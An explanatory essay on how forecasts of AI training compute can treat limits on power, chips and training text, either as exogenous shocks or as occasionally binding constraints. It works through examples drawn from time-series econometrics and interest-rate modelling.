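# Resource Limits in AI Scaling Forecasts: Modelled as Shocks or as Constraints

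## What is a resource ceiling, and when does it bind?

Developers train a modern AI system by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over a large body of data. The number of operations is the system's training compute, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Systems with more training compute have generally been more capable, so forecasters of AI progress tend to start by asking how fast compute will grow. That growth requires electric power, specialised chips and training text. A resource ceiling is the most of one such input that developers can get at a given time, and it may rise from year to year. Ceilings make forecasting harder because they limit growth in some years and have no effect in others.

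### Extending a straight line

The standard forecast begins with a chart. The forecaster plots the training compute of past AI models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale where each equal step up is an equal multiplication, then fits a straight line and extends it:

log₁₀ C(t) = a + b·t

Here C is training compute, t is time in years, and the slope b is the number of powers of ten gained per year. A straight line on this scale means growth by the same factor every year.

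Most of these forecasts draw on public data kept by the research institute Epoch AI. Its *Trends in AI*, last updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. That is a slope of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. An older Epoch AI regression, on 428 notable models of all kinds released since 2010, found growth by a factor of 4.7 a year, although the chart's headline gives 4.4. The regression line accounted for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. Individual models scatter widely around it, as expected in a dataset that mixes large commercial models with small academic ones.

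The largest training run on public record, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run in mid-2030 will take 3,125 times as much, or roughly 1.6×10³⁰ FLOP. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation and gets about 3,000-fold growth by 2030. Elsewhere it cites forecasts in which supplies of energy, chips and data leave room for a 125-fold increase by the same date, which is equivalent to only three years of fivefold growth. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since the report also judges current growth rates feasible until about 2030.

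In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count it in the method's favour that it rests on observed data and that Moore's law, a similar extrapolation, did reasonably well. But they object that the method assumes continuity, so it gives forecasters no warning of a plateau.

Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. It also fitted separate trends to the sources of that growth, and found that the number of chips in a training run grew by a factor of 1.7 a year, the length of the run by 1.5, and the speed of each chip by 1.4. (The product of these is about 3.6 rather than 4.2 because different models lack different data.) According to Epoch AI, runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and frontier developers will reach that length around 2027,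 give or take two years. If run length then stopped growing and the rest of the growth continued, compute would grow by a factor of 2.8 a year. Developers may well make up the difference with more chips, as Epoch AI says, but a straight-line extrapolation of total compute doesn't show that they would have to.

### The smaller of two numbers

To reason about limits, a forecaster needs two paths where the trend chart has one. The first is the unconstrained trend, the path that compute (or any other quantity) would follow if no resource limit held it back. Another name for it is latent demand, because nobody can observe it while a limit is in force. The second path is the ceiling. What developers actually use is whichever is lower:

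observed use = min(demand, ceiling)

A ceiling binds when demand exceeds it and is slack when demand does not. Suppose demand grows fivefold a year while supply doubles:

- Year 1: demand is 100 and the ceiling is 200, so use is 100 and the ceiling is slack.
- Year 2: demand is 500 and the ceiling is 400, so use is 400 and the ceiling binds.

The year 1 data would look the same whether the ceiling was 200 or two million, so a long run of points on the trend line is no evidence of how far away the ceiling is. In year 2, a fifth of demand goes unmet, but measured use still quadruples, which is within Epoch AI's interval for the normal trend. The slowdown becomes clear only from year 3, when use keeps growing but can only double each year because that is how fast the ceiling rises.

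If demand D keeps growing by a factor g each year and the ceiling K keeps growing by a smaller factor h, the ceiling starts to bind after ln(K/D) / ln(g/h) years.

The world's installed computing power limits what any AI company can use, and this ceiling is slack now but on course to bind. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's illustration starts the two companies' combined share at 20% and applies those two growth rates, so the share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. At those rates it would reach 100% after 5.6 years, but the ceiling would bind sooner because other users will not give up all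 their chips. After that, the two companies' computing power could grow only as fast as the world's stock.

Such a date deserves little trust. Epoch AI calls the evidence too limited for stable trendlines, and the date depends on the gap between two similar growth rates. If the world's stock grew by a factor of 3.5 a year rather than 3, the crossing would be 12 years away instead of 5.6.

### Power, chips and text

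What a ceiling does once it binds depends on whether the resource can pile up.

Electric power is a flow that a data centre draws on continuously, and output that a power station could have produced last year cannot be used this year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the draw of one AI chip at about 1,000 watts under full load, so a gigawatt can run at most about a million chips, and fewer once cooling is included. A fixed power supply therefore limits the number of chips running at once. It limits compute a little less tightly, because leading chips do about 40% more calculation per watt each year. An operator who kept replacing old chips with new ones could multiply compute by up to 1.4 a year on the same power, but that would fall well short if demand grew fivefold a year.

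AI chips accumulate because those bought last year still work. The largest designers had shipped about 20 million by late 2025. A cap on yearly production therefore slows growth in the total but doesn't stop it. If factories ship 10 million chips every year, the total still goes from 10 million to 20, 30 and 40 million, growing by 100%, then 50%, then 33%. Growth slows further as old chips become outdated. In Epoch AI's data, the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years, so under constant production the number of chips suitable for frontier training would level off at no more than about four years' output.

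AI chip production has its own ceiling, set by the scarcest of several inputs. A finished chip needs a logic die (the part that calculates), high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers took more than 90% of the world's supply of memory of this kind and of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. It concludes that memory and packaging were the main bottlenecks. If so, another logic factory would have added almost nothing to AI chip output that year.

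Training text is a stock too, but training does not use it up. Bengio and colleagues put the high-quality text on the public internet at about 10¹³ tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and report that the datasets developers already use are approaching that size. Those datasets have grown about 2.5 times a year, far faster than people write. When fresh text runs short, a developer can train on the same text again, and competitors can use it too, but each further pass improves the model less than the one before. The min formula therefore works well for power, where nothing makes up for a missing megawatt, but poorly for text, where a shortage lowers the return on extra compute without setting a fixed point at which training has to stop.

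### Why a ceiling binds for a while and then stops

When power or chips run short, prices rise and suppliers invest in new capacity, which eases the shortage once it opens. The delay before it opens, called the lead time, turns a surge in demand into a shortage lasting years. The lead time is about two years for a gigawatt data centre, according to Epoch AI's figures, and two to four years for a chip factory, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security.

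CNAS describes chip packaging as a binding constraint in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that capacity then rose from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to around 70,000 at the end of 2025. The two disagree somewhat about when the constraint eased, since Epoch AI still counts packaging among the bottlenecks of 2025, while CNAS in May 2026 quotes an industry assessment of "tight but easing". Part of the easing was only relative, because memory and logic dies had become scarcer and an input stops being the limit once another runs out first. CNAS reports a similar shift in what constrained AI companies overall, with power the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025 and chips in 2026.

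How long a shortage lasts also depends on decisions suppliers made years earlier. The leading chip manufacturer, TSMC, and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because they remembered overbuilding after the pandemic. CNAS traces the present shortage in part to that caution. Demand and the ceiling also affect each other. If a company expects a power shortage, it orders fewer chips, which gives chip makers less reason to expand, so a power shortage now can contribute to a chip shortage later.

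Some resource ceilings remain even with more investment. More money will not make a two-year training run economical, and it does little to increase the amount of text people have already written.

### From compute to capability

Most forecast readers mainly want to know what AI systems will be able to do, which depends on algorithms as well as compute. Forecasters therefore use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows about 30-fold a year, and it would still grow sixfold a year if training compute stopped growing. The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with estimates from separate families of models ranging from no gain to 50-fold.

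A common measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated reliability, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation organisation METR, describes the procedure. Experts do a set of timed tasks, mostly in software, the AI attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of the AI's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty rather than the AI's working time, which is usually much shorter than the person's.

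Bengio and colleagues report that the 80% horizon doubled about every seven months over six years. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite could not give dependable readings above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

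*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links the two measures in one equation:

log Y = α + γ log A + γ log C

Y is the time horizon, A is the level of algorithms, C is training compute, and α and γ are constants. Because the same γ multiplies the logarithms of A and C, Y depends on them only through their product, A×C, which is effective compute. If the equation is right, a ceiling on compute slows the growth of the time horizon but does not stop it while algorithms keep improving.

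### Two ways to model a shortage

A forecaster who expects a shortage can keep the straight trend line and lower it by hand for a few years, for example by assuming that compute will run 30% below trend in 2027 and 2028 and then recover. Economists call this an exogenous shock, because the forecaster chooses the dates, the depth and the manner of recovery, and nothing else in the model can change them. If the forecaster later assumes that demand will grow more slowly, the shortfall is still 30%.

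The alternative is to project both the ceiling and demand, and take the lower of the two in each year. The two projections then determine when a shortage starts and how deep it is, and if demand grows more slowly, the shortage comes later or never. Economists call this an occasionally binding constraint. This method is harder because the forecaster has to estimate future supply as well as what demand would be without the ceiling, which nobody can observe while the ceiling binds.

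Both models can describe the same power shortage or the same missing chips. Does the forecast depend on which one the forecaster chooses?

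## How does a trend model treat a shortage as a shock?

A forecaster who treats a shortage as a shock adds one term to the straight-line trend:

log₁₀ C(t) = a + b·t + d·S(t)

As before, C is training compute and b is the slope. S(t) is a series of numbers that the forecaster chooses in advance to mark when the shortage is in force, and d is the size of the shortage. Because the scale is logarithmic, d represents a percentage loss. If the shortage removes 30% of compute, d is log₁₀ 0.7, or about −0.155.

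### Pulse, step and ramp

S usually has one of three shapes, which McLeod and Vingilis (2005), in *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis*, define for an event at time T:

- Pulse: S is 1 at time T and 0 at all other times.
- Step: S is 0 before T and 1 from T onwards.
- Ramp: S is 0 before T, then 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The shape of the shock determines whether compute ever catches up with its unconstrained trend. In this invented example, compute is 1 in 2026, the trend is fivefold growth a year, and a 30% shortage begins in 2027.

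| Year | No shortage | Pulse | Step | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2027 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2028 | 25 | 25 | 17.5 | 12.3 |
| 2029 | 125 | 125 | 87.5 | 42.9 |
| 2030 | 625 | 625 | 437.5 | 150 |

All three versions give the same figure for 2027, so data from that year could not show which was right. With a pulse, compute returns to trend in 2028, which takes sevenfold growth that year. With a step, growth returns to fivefold a year, but compute stays 30% below trend permanently and every later milestone arrives about 2.7 months late. With a ramp, growth stays at 3.5-fold a year and compute falls another 2.7 months behind each year, reaching 24% of trend by 2030.

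Forecasters can also combine the shapes. If a shortage holds compute 30% below trend in 2027 and 2028 and compute then recovers fully, they can model it as a step down in 2027 and an equal step up in 2029.

Forecasts about growth rates are easy to model with the wrong shape. "Growth will slow for a year and then return to normal" describes a step, although it sounds like a pulse. One year of 3.5-fold growth leaves compute 30% below trend, and it stays 30% below when growth returns to normal. To catch up, compute has to grow faster than normal for a while. SAS's *The ARIMA Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, similarly warns that a step applied to the changes in a series, rather than to the series itself, produces a ramp.

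Which shape fits best depends partly on the resource. A pulse fits a power cut well if the chips switch back on afterwards. Lost chip production doesn't quite fit any of the three. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips was due to grow from 20 million to 40, 80 and 160 million over three years, and an earthquake cuts the first year's production by 10 million. If factories then return to their planned output, the stock reaches 30, 70 and 150 million, which is 25%, 12.5% and about 6% below plan. Nobody replaces the lost chips, but the shortfall is a smaller share of the total each year, so the forecaster needs an effect that fades gradually.

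### Measuring the effect of a known event

The statisticians George Box and George Tiao set out the method in *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems* (1975). They described the event's effect with difference equations, which allow it to build up or fade over several periods. They applied the method to the consumer price index and to smog in Los Angeles. In the smog study, as Atkinson et al. (1997) describe it, they analysed the effects of a freeway that opened in 1960 and of changes to car engines in 1966. They already knew the dates of these events and used the data to estimate d, the size of the effect.

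Even when the date is known, estimating d takes a fair amount of data. McLeod and Vingilis planned a study of whether late-night road deaths rose after Ontario moved bar closing time from 1 am to 2 am on 1 May 1996. Under their most cautious assumptions, seven years of monthly figures gave an 87% chance of detecting a rise of one standard deviation, and five years gave 76%.

A forecaster of AI compute who expects a shortage in 2028 has no figures from after the event. The forecaster can still do the arithmetic, but has to estimate both d and the date by judgement.

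### The oil price shock of 1973

Economists used the same device to ask whether an economy catches up after a shock. If output is trend-stationary, it gradually returns to its old trend line after a recession. Output with a unit root has no fixed trend line to return to, so each shock shifts its level permanently. Nelson and Plosser examined 14 American economic series in 1982 and found a unit root in 13 of them, which suggested that most shocks were permanent (recounted in *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks*, Byrne and Perman, 2006).

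Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that standard unit-root tests fail when a trend has a single break. If a series follows two trend lines and a researcher fits only one, the series will spend long periods on the same side of the line, much as a series with a unit root would. Perron therefore added the breaks himself, using a step (a sudden change of level) at the 1929 crash for the Nelson and Plosser series. For quarterly postwar American output, he used a ramp (a change of slope) at the 1973 oil price shock.

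With the breaks included, Perron could reject the unit root for postwar output and for all of the 14 series except consumer prices, interest rates and the velocity of money. He concluded that only the 1929 and 1973 shocks had persistent effects and that output recovered from the rest.

Perron made this conclusion conditional on treating both events as exogenous shocks. His equation does not include the price of oil. It represents the oil shock only with a variable that is zero until 1973, a year he chose, and then starts to rise.

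### Choosing the date with hindsight

Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, had already objected to an earlier version of this work. Researchers who test for a break in 1973 have usually looked at a chart first, or heard from someone who has, and the standard tests don't allow for that. To measure the effect, he fitted two models with no break to American output from 1948 to 1987, used them to generate 1,000 artificial histories, and searched each for the date that looked most like a break. A test that should find a nonexistent break 5% of the time found one in 98% of the histories from one model and in all of those from the other.

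The problem arose partly because the textbook thresholds were too low for this kind of data. After Christiano corrected them, the false alarm rate was still 65 to 72%. It fell to between 17 and 20% when he searched only the years 1973 to 1978. For Perron's own test on postwar output, allowing for the search weakened the result from roughly the 10% significance level to between 15 and 30%.

In *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, Zivot and Andrews (1990) estimate the break date from the data. Their procedure runs Perron's test at every possible date, keeps the date least favourable to the unit root, and compares the result with a stricter threshold that allows for the search. The evidence against a unit root became weaker for many series but stronger for several, including industrial production and real GNP. Byrne and Perman count 10 series out of 13 without a unit root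 in Perron's results and only 3 in Zivot and Andrews's. (Their total seems to leave out unemployment, the one series in which Nelson and Plosser had found no unit root.) When Lumsdaine and Papell (1997) allowed two breaks, the count was 5. Whether shocks appeared to be permanent depended a good deal on how many breaks the researcher allowed and on whether the researcher chose the dates or estimated them from the data.

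Perron's later work also estimates the break dates. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, describe a method that compares possible sets of dates and keeps the set with the smallest sum of squared errors. Kim, Leybourne and Newbold (1999), in *Spurious rejections by Perron tests*, found that putting a break at the wrong date can mislead the test in a wider range of cases than ignoring the break.

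Christiano's objection applies to anyone who sees a kink in a chart of AI compute, remembers that power was short that year and adds a break there. Estimating the break date resolves the objection for past kinks, but it can't identify future ones because these methods only search existing data. An estimated date also doesn't explain the break, because the model still contains no cause for it.

### One-off events and growth caps in Prophet

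Prophet, an open-source forecasting program from Facebook, can model a limit either as a shock or as a cap on growth. Prophet's *Handling Shocks* applies the shock option to pedestrian counts from a sensor in central Melbourne, where foot traffic collapsed during the COVID-19 lockdowns. Under the default settings, the program treats the collapses and rebounds as part of the trend and produces a rather optimistic forecast. To correct this, the documentation recommends entering four lockdowns as one-off "holidays", each with a start and end date (21 March to 6 June 2020 for the first). Prophet then estimates how much each lockdown reduced foot traffic, and the forecast becomes more moderate. The forecast includes no further lockdowns because the user entered no future dates.

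Prophet's *Forecasting Growth* describes the other option, in which the user selects a logistic trend, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a maximum. The user enters that maximum for every past and future date, and it can rise over time. If it stays fixed at K, the relative growth rate at level C is proportional to 1 − C/K, so growth is nearly exponential at first and its relative rate has halved when C reaches half of K. The maximum and the fitted trend determine when growth slows, so the user doesn't enter a date for the slowdown.

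That makes the cap a simple constraint, although it differs from the min formula, under which use grows at full speed until it reaches the ceiling. Prophet also doesn't model power stations or chip factories, so someone has to forecast the cap separately, just as someone has to supply the dates of a lockdown.

### Disruptions at random

A forecaster may be fairly confident that some disruption will happen but have no idea when. Instead of picking a date, the forecaster can give each year a probability that a disruption begins. A simulation then randomly determines, year by year, whether one begins and, if so, how long it lasts. The forecaster runs the simulation thousands of times and reports the spread of results.

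Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a disruption that delays progress by nine months. The expected delay is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 months per year, or 4.5 months over five years. No simulated future contains a delay of 4.5 months, because there is a 59% chance of no disruption and otherwise the delay is at least nine months. Over ten years the expected delay is nine months, with a 35% chance of no disruption and a 26% chance of two or more.

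Each of these disruptions causes a single, lasting drop in compute relative to the trend. If the trend is fivefold growth a year, losing nine months leaves compute at 30% of trend from then on. Averaged over many simulations on the logarithmic scale, these randomly timed drops look like steady growth at a lower rate, about 4.4-fold a year. These figures assume that developers never make up the lost time. If compute returned to trend after each disruption, the delays would not accumulate, and the chance of finding compute below trend on any given date would be only 7 or 8%.

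The length of a disruption can be random too. If a disruption has a one-in-nine chance of ending each month, it still lasts nine months on average, but half end within six months and about one in eight lasts longer than 18. The expected delay over ten years stays at nine months, while its standard deviation rises from 8.5 months to 12.

Economists can estimate such numbers for recessions from history. Hamilton (1989) modelled American output as a series that switches at random between periods of growth and decline, and inferred the switches from the data. He estimated that a typical recession is associated with a permanent 3% drop in output, which is again a step. He could do this because recessions recur. Large disruptions to AI compute have been too few to estimate their frequency this way, so the forecaster has to choose the 10% and the nine months by judgement. The 10% also stays the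 same whether chips are plentiful or every supplier has sold out, unless the forecaster ties it to supply and demand.

### What the forecaster has to know already

The shock method suits wars, export bans and natural disasters because their causes lie mostly outside the AI industry. An equation for chip demand would not predict an earthquake in Taiwan, for example. An export ban may also have an official start date. A model with a built-in ceiling has little advantage here, because it would need the same information, entered as a sudden drop in the ceiling. The shock version is also easy to challenge, because anyone who expects a loss of 50% rather than 30% can change one number and rerun the forecast. The resulting compute path can then go directly into a model of AI capability.

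To model a change as a shock, the user must know its date and general form, and the series must behave the same way afterwards as it did before, according to the manual that Estima publishes for its statistics program RATS. The manual gives the example of a country that devalues its currency and then tries to hold it steady against the dollar. The date is known, but the exchange rate no longer moves as it used to. An export ban on chips could fail the second condition if the target country responded by building its own chip industry.

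Shortages that come from growth itself are much harder to handle this way, because nobody announces in advance when demand for power will overtake supply. The forecaster has to supply the start, depth and length of the shortage as inputs, although these are what a reader most wants the forecast to predict. Packt's *Modeling shocks such as COVID-19 lockdowns*, from a handbook on the forecasting program Prophet, concedes that in the middle of the pandemic the program would have had as much difficulty as the experts in predicting when it would end. Prophet's documentation points out that adding an outside variable, such as an index of power shortages, helps only if the forecaster controls that variable or can predict it much better than the original series.

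Modelling a shortage as a shock also means assuming that supply of the scarce resource, after any gains in efficiency, keeps growing as fast as the compute trend. Compute that stays 30% below a fivefold trend, for example, is still growing fivefold a year. A forecaster who expects power to grow more slowly can enter a larger loss for each successive year, but choosing those losses sensibly requires working out supply and demand year by year, which is what a constraint model does.

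## How does a model build the ceiling in as a constraint?

A model with a built-in ceiling has two sets of equations, one for years when demand for the resource is below the ceiling and one for years when demand exceeds it and the ceiling binds. In the simplest case, the sets differ only in the equation for resource use, which equals demand in the first set and the ceiling in the second. Other relationships, such as the effect of compute on capability, stay the same.

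If the forecaster can project demand and the ceiling separately, the min formula does all of this in one step. The calculation is harder when a shortage itself changes demand or supply. For example, companies that expect a chip shortage order early, and chip makers with long waiting lists build factories. The forecaster then can't work out demand without knowing whether there is a shortage, which itself depends on demand. Economists have found several ways round this circularity, mostly while studying interest rates.

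### What one more chip is worth

Suppose a developer's first chip is worth $60,000 to it, and the value of an extra chip falls by $200 for every thousand it already has. Chips cost $30,000. The developer wants 150,000, because at that point an extra chip is worth what it costs. If it can get only 100,000, one more chip would be worth $40,000, which is $10,000 more than the purchase price. That $10,000 gain from one more unit of the scarce resource is the shadow price. It falls to $2,000 if the developer can get 140,000 chips, and to zero at 150,000 or more, when the limit is slack.

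So either the shadow price is zero or there is no spare capacity. Swarbrick (2021), in *Occasionally Binding Constraints in Large Models*, a review for the Bank of Canada, puts this into one equation for a household with a borrowing limit. In terms of chips it is:

min(shadow price, spare capacity) = 0

Neither number can be negative, and at least one of them has to be zero. Economists add this equation to a model when people in the model choose the limited quantity themselves. It replaces the switch between the two sets of equations.

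The shadow price can fall to zero even if supply doesn't grow. If the seller raises its price to $40,000, the developer wants only 100,000 chips, and the limit no longer restricts it. If the seller keeps the price at $30,000, the developer joins a waiting list. A forecaster who sees no waiting list therefore needs to check prices before concluding that chips are plentiful.

With two limits, the shadow prices show which one is worth relaxing, unless both bind at the same point. If the developer can get 100,000 chips and has power for exactly 100,000, adding only chips or only power gains nothing. The $10,000 is the value of relaxing both limits together, and any split of it between the two shadow prices is mathematically valid. *Introduction to Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints (MPECs) and Bilevel Optimization* (2026) says that there is guaranteed to be a single set of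 shadow prices if the binding limits are linearly independent, which means roughly that none of them duplicates the others.

### The floor under interest rates

The most studied limit of this kind is a floor. A central bank cuts its short-term interest rate when inflation is low or the economy is weak, to encourage borrowing and spending, and raises it when inflation is high. Economists often describe this behaviour with a formula, the Taylor rule, which calculates the rate from inflation and output. In a deep recession the formula might give −3%. But cash pays 0%, and if a bank account paid much less than that, savers would withdraw their money. Models usually put the floor at exactly zero:

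actual rate = max(0, rate from the formula)

This is the min formula upside down, and the same methods work for both. Economists call the rate from the formula the shadow rate. Like latent demand for compute, it is visible only while the limit is slack. (The shadow rate is not a shadow price. It is the level the interest rate would have without the floor, whereas a shadow price is the value of relaxing a limit.)

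According to Swarbrick, few economists studied the floor on interest rates until Japan's experience from 1995 onwards, and most of the research followed the global financial crisis, when rates in the United States, the United Kingdom and elsewhere fell to about zero.

Once interest rates reach the floor, a central bank can't cut them further to soften a recession. *OccBin* (Guerrieri and Iacoviello, 2015) simulated a sudden, large increase in households' desire to save. Output fell by about 4% in a version of the model without the floor and by about 6% with it. The two versions gave the same forecasts for small disturbances, which never brought the rate down to zero.

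### Guess, solve, check, repeat

OccBin is also the name of Guerrieri and Iacoviello's free software for solving such models. It breaks the circularity by guessing the periods in which the limit binds, solving the model as if the guess were right, and checking the result. An invented example with chips, in thousands, shows the idea:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned orders | 90 | 140 | 150 |
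| Supply | 100 | 110 | 160 |

Suppose developers who foresee a shortage order half of the missing chips a year early.

1. Guess that there is no shortage. Orders are then 90, 140 and 150. Orders in year 2 exceed supply, so the guess is wrong.
2. Guess a shortage in year 2 only. Developers expect to be 30 short, so they bring 15 orders forward. That raises orders in year 1 to 105, which is more than supply, so this guess is wrong too.
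3. Guess a shortage in years 1 and 2. In year 1 developers get 10 of the 15 extra chips. In year 2 they still want 130 and get 110. In year 3 orders of 150 are below supply (assuming the 20 unfilled orders lapse). Every year matches the guess, so the search stops.

Year 1 has a shortage only because developers expect one in year 2. A forecaster who applied the min formula to planned orders would have predicted use of 90 in year 1 and missed the shortage.

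OccBin does this for large systems of linear equations. Its first guess usually comes from solving the model without the limit. It then starts at the date after which the limit no longer binds, according to the guess, and works backwards one period at a time, using the slack or the binding equations as the guess requires. Once it reaches the present, it calculates the path forwards and compares the result with the guess. The method works only if the search converges, as *Equilibrium Selection and Closure in DSGE Solution Methods* (2026) notes.

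How long people expect the limit to bind also matters. A developer that expects a one-year chip shortage may simply wait, while one that expects a ten-year shortage may design its own chips. Modellers miss this difference if they solve the model once as if the limit never binds and once as if it always does, then switch between the two solutions. Guerrieri and Iacoviello tried this shortcut on a small model of an asset price. Whenever the interest rate hit its floor, investors in the model behaved as if it would stay there forever, which caused a spurious jump in the asset price.

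OccBin requires the model to return eventually to one of its two regimes, called the reference regime, if no further shocks occur. In interest-rate models, this is normally the slack regime. A compute model in which demand always grows faster than supply would never return to the slack regime, so the forecaster would have to make the binding regime the reference, which OccBin allows.

Guerrieri and Iacoviello checked OccBin against much slower solutions that they could treat as exact. In a model where investment couldn't fall below 97.5% of its normal level, both methods had the limit binding in 38 periods out of 100. The two methods agreed less closely in the interest-rate model, where OccBin had the rate at its floor 4.2% of the time, against 7.13% in the more exact solution.

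Most of that gap seems to arise because people in an OccBin model assume that nothing unexpected will happen later. They react to a limit they can see coming, but take no precautions against a shortage that is merely possible. In Swarbrick's borrowing example, a method with the same assumption put households' average savings about a fifth too low. An OccBin model of chips would similarly leave out a developer that stockpiles because it thinks there is a 30% chance of a war over Taiwan.

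In exchange, OccBin can solve a large, widely used model of the American economy, with the interest-rate floor added, in a fraction of a second. Guerrieri and Iacoviello cite 25 minutes for a more exact method to solve a simplified version of the same model. Boehl (2021) speeds up the calculation further with a formula that gives the solution directly once the expected duration of the limit is known.

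### Switching with a probability

Binning and Maih (2017), in *Modelling Occasionally Binding Constraints Using Regime-Switching*, let chance decide when the model moves between the slack and binding equations, but tie the odds to how close the limit is. For the interest-rate floor they use:

P(floor binds next quarter) = 1 / (1 + exp(2000 × (shadow rate − floor)))

The rates here are quarterly fractions, so one percentage point a year is 0.0025. If the shadow rate is one point above the floor, the chance that the floor binds next quarter is 0.7%. The chance is 22% when the shadow rate is 0.25 points above the floor and 50% when the two are equal. The chance of leaving the floor follows a matching formula and rises as the shadow rate recovers. Where people choose the limited quantity themselves, as with borrowing, Binning and Maih use the shadow price instead, and the limit becomes more likely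 to stop binding as that price gets closer to zero.

People in this kind of model know that the limit might bind soon, so they can take precautions, which they can't in OccBin. Other behaviour can also differ between the two regimes. For instance, central banks at the floor started buying bonds on a large scale, and a government facing a power shortage might ration grid connections.

Binning and Maih also ran the model with a fixed 4% chance per quarter of hitting the floor and a fixed 20% chance of leaving it, so normal times last 25 quarters on average and spells at the floor last five. With fixed odds, the limit is a randomly timed shock, like the disruptions in the previous section. If the odds instead depend on the gap between demand and supply, the limit becomes close to a constraint, and it gets closer the more steeply the odds change with the gap.

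The match is never perfect, because the model can stay in the slack regime by chance for a period after demand has passed the ceiling. That did not happen in the simulation Binning and Maih report, where the interest rate never went below zero. The forecaster also has to choose the probability formula. Swarbrick found regime switching more accurate than OccBin on his borrowing example, and attributed the remaining error largely to the choice of formula.

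### Estimating the hidden part

Both methods need a model of how people make decisions, but a vector autoregression needs much less. It relates each of several series, such as inflation, unemployment and the interest rate, to the recent values of all of them, using coefficients estimated from data. Mavroeidis (2021), in *Identification at the Zero Lower Bound*, adapts it to a series with a limit. He rejects fixed-odds switching for this purpose because it can't guarantee that the limit holds and doesn't account for economic events causing the switch.

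He calls the result a censored and kinked structural vector autoregression. Duffy, Mavroeidis and Wycherley (2026), in *Stationarity with Occasionally Binding Constraints*, write it as follows:

φ₀⁺y⁺(t) + φ₀⁻y⁻(t) + Φ₀x(t) = c + Σᵢ [φᵢ⁺y⁺(t−i) + φᵢ⁻y⁻(t−i) + Φᵢx(t−i)] + u(t)

Here y is the variable with the limit, x contains all the other variables, c is a constant and u is a random disturbance. The sum runs over earlier periods. The model splits y at its limit b:

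y⁺ = max(y, b) and y⁻ = min(y, b)

y⁺ moves only while y is above b, and y⁻ only while y is below it; otherwise each stays at b. The two parts have different coefficients, so the relationship between y and the other variables can bend, or kink, at the limit. The model is censored because the statistician usually sees only y⁺. In the interest-rate case, y is the shadow rate. Below the floor, it measures how far the central bank would cut if it could, and the bank may ease policy in other ways, such as buying bonds.

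Chips have a ceiling, so the visible part is sales and the hidden part is unmet orders. Suppose investment in chip factories follows this rule:

investment = 0.2 × (sales + m × unmet orders)

Supply is 100 and orders are 150, so sales are 100 and unmet orders are 50. If chip makers ignore unmet orders, m is 0 and investment is 20. If they give unmet orders the same weight as sales, m is 1 and investment is 30, as it would be without a ceiling. Mavroeidis calls the first case kinked and the second censored, and his general model allows anything in between. Using quarterly US data from 1960 onwards, he rejected the hypothesis that monetary policy has no effect at the interest-rate floor, and found some evidence that it is less effective there than usual.

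The limit can change over time, which is useful for ceilings that rise each year, but the statistician has to know when it is binding. That is easy to see when a central bank's rate is at zero, but harder with chips, because a buyer may not disclose how many of its orders went unfilled. Ordinary regression also gives wrong answers on data that include periods at the limit, so Mavroeidis uses a method that treats the values hidden by the limit as unknowns.

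Anyone running such a model far into the future should check that it doesn't explode. Duffy and colleagues point out that it can explode even when the slack and binding equations are each stable on their own. Suppose that under one set of equations A becomes twice last year's B and B becomes zero, while under the other B becomes twice last year's A and A becomes zero. Either set on its own brings both numbers to zero within two years, but alternating between them can double the total every year. One test they describe requires the model to be stable under every possible order of the two sets. They also describe less strict tests, because some of those orders could never occur in the model.

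### Rounding off the corner

The graph of the min formula has a sharp corner where demand meets the ceiling. Many standard algorithms rely on slopes and work poorly there, so modellers often replace the corner with a smooth curve.

One such curve is logistic growth, the S-shaped trend that the forecasting program Prophet offers. Suppose compute starts at 1, would grow fivefold a year without a limit, and has a fixed ceiling of 100:

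| Year | No ceiling | Min formula | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| 3 | 125 | 100 | 56 |
| 4 | 625 | 100 | 86 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 100 | 97 |

The logistic curve slows well before the ceiling and nears it later than the min formula does. In year 3 it is 44% below the min formula, although both use the same ceiling and initial growth rate.

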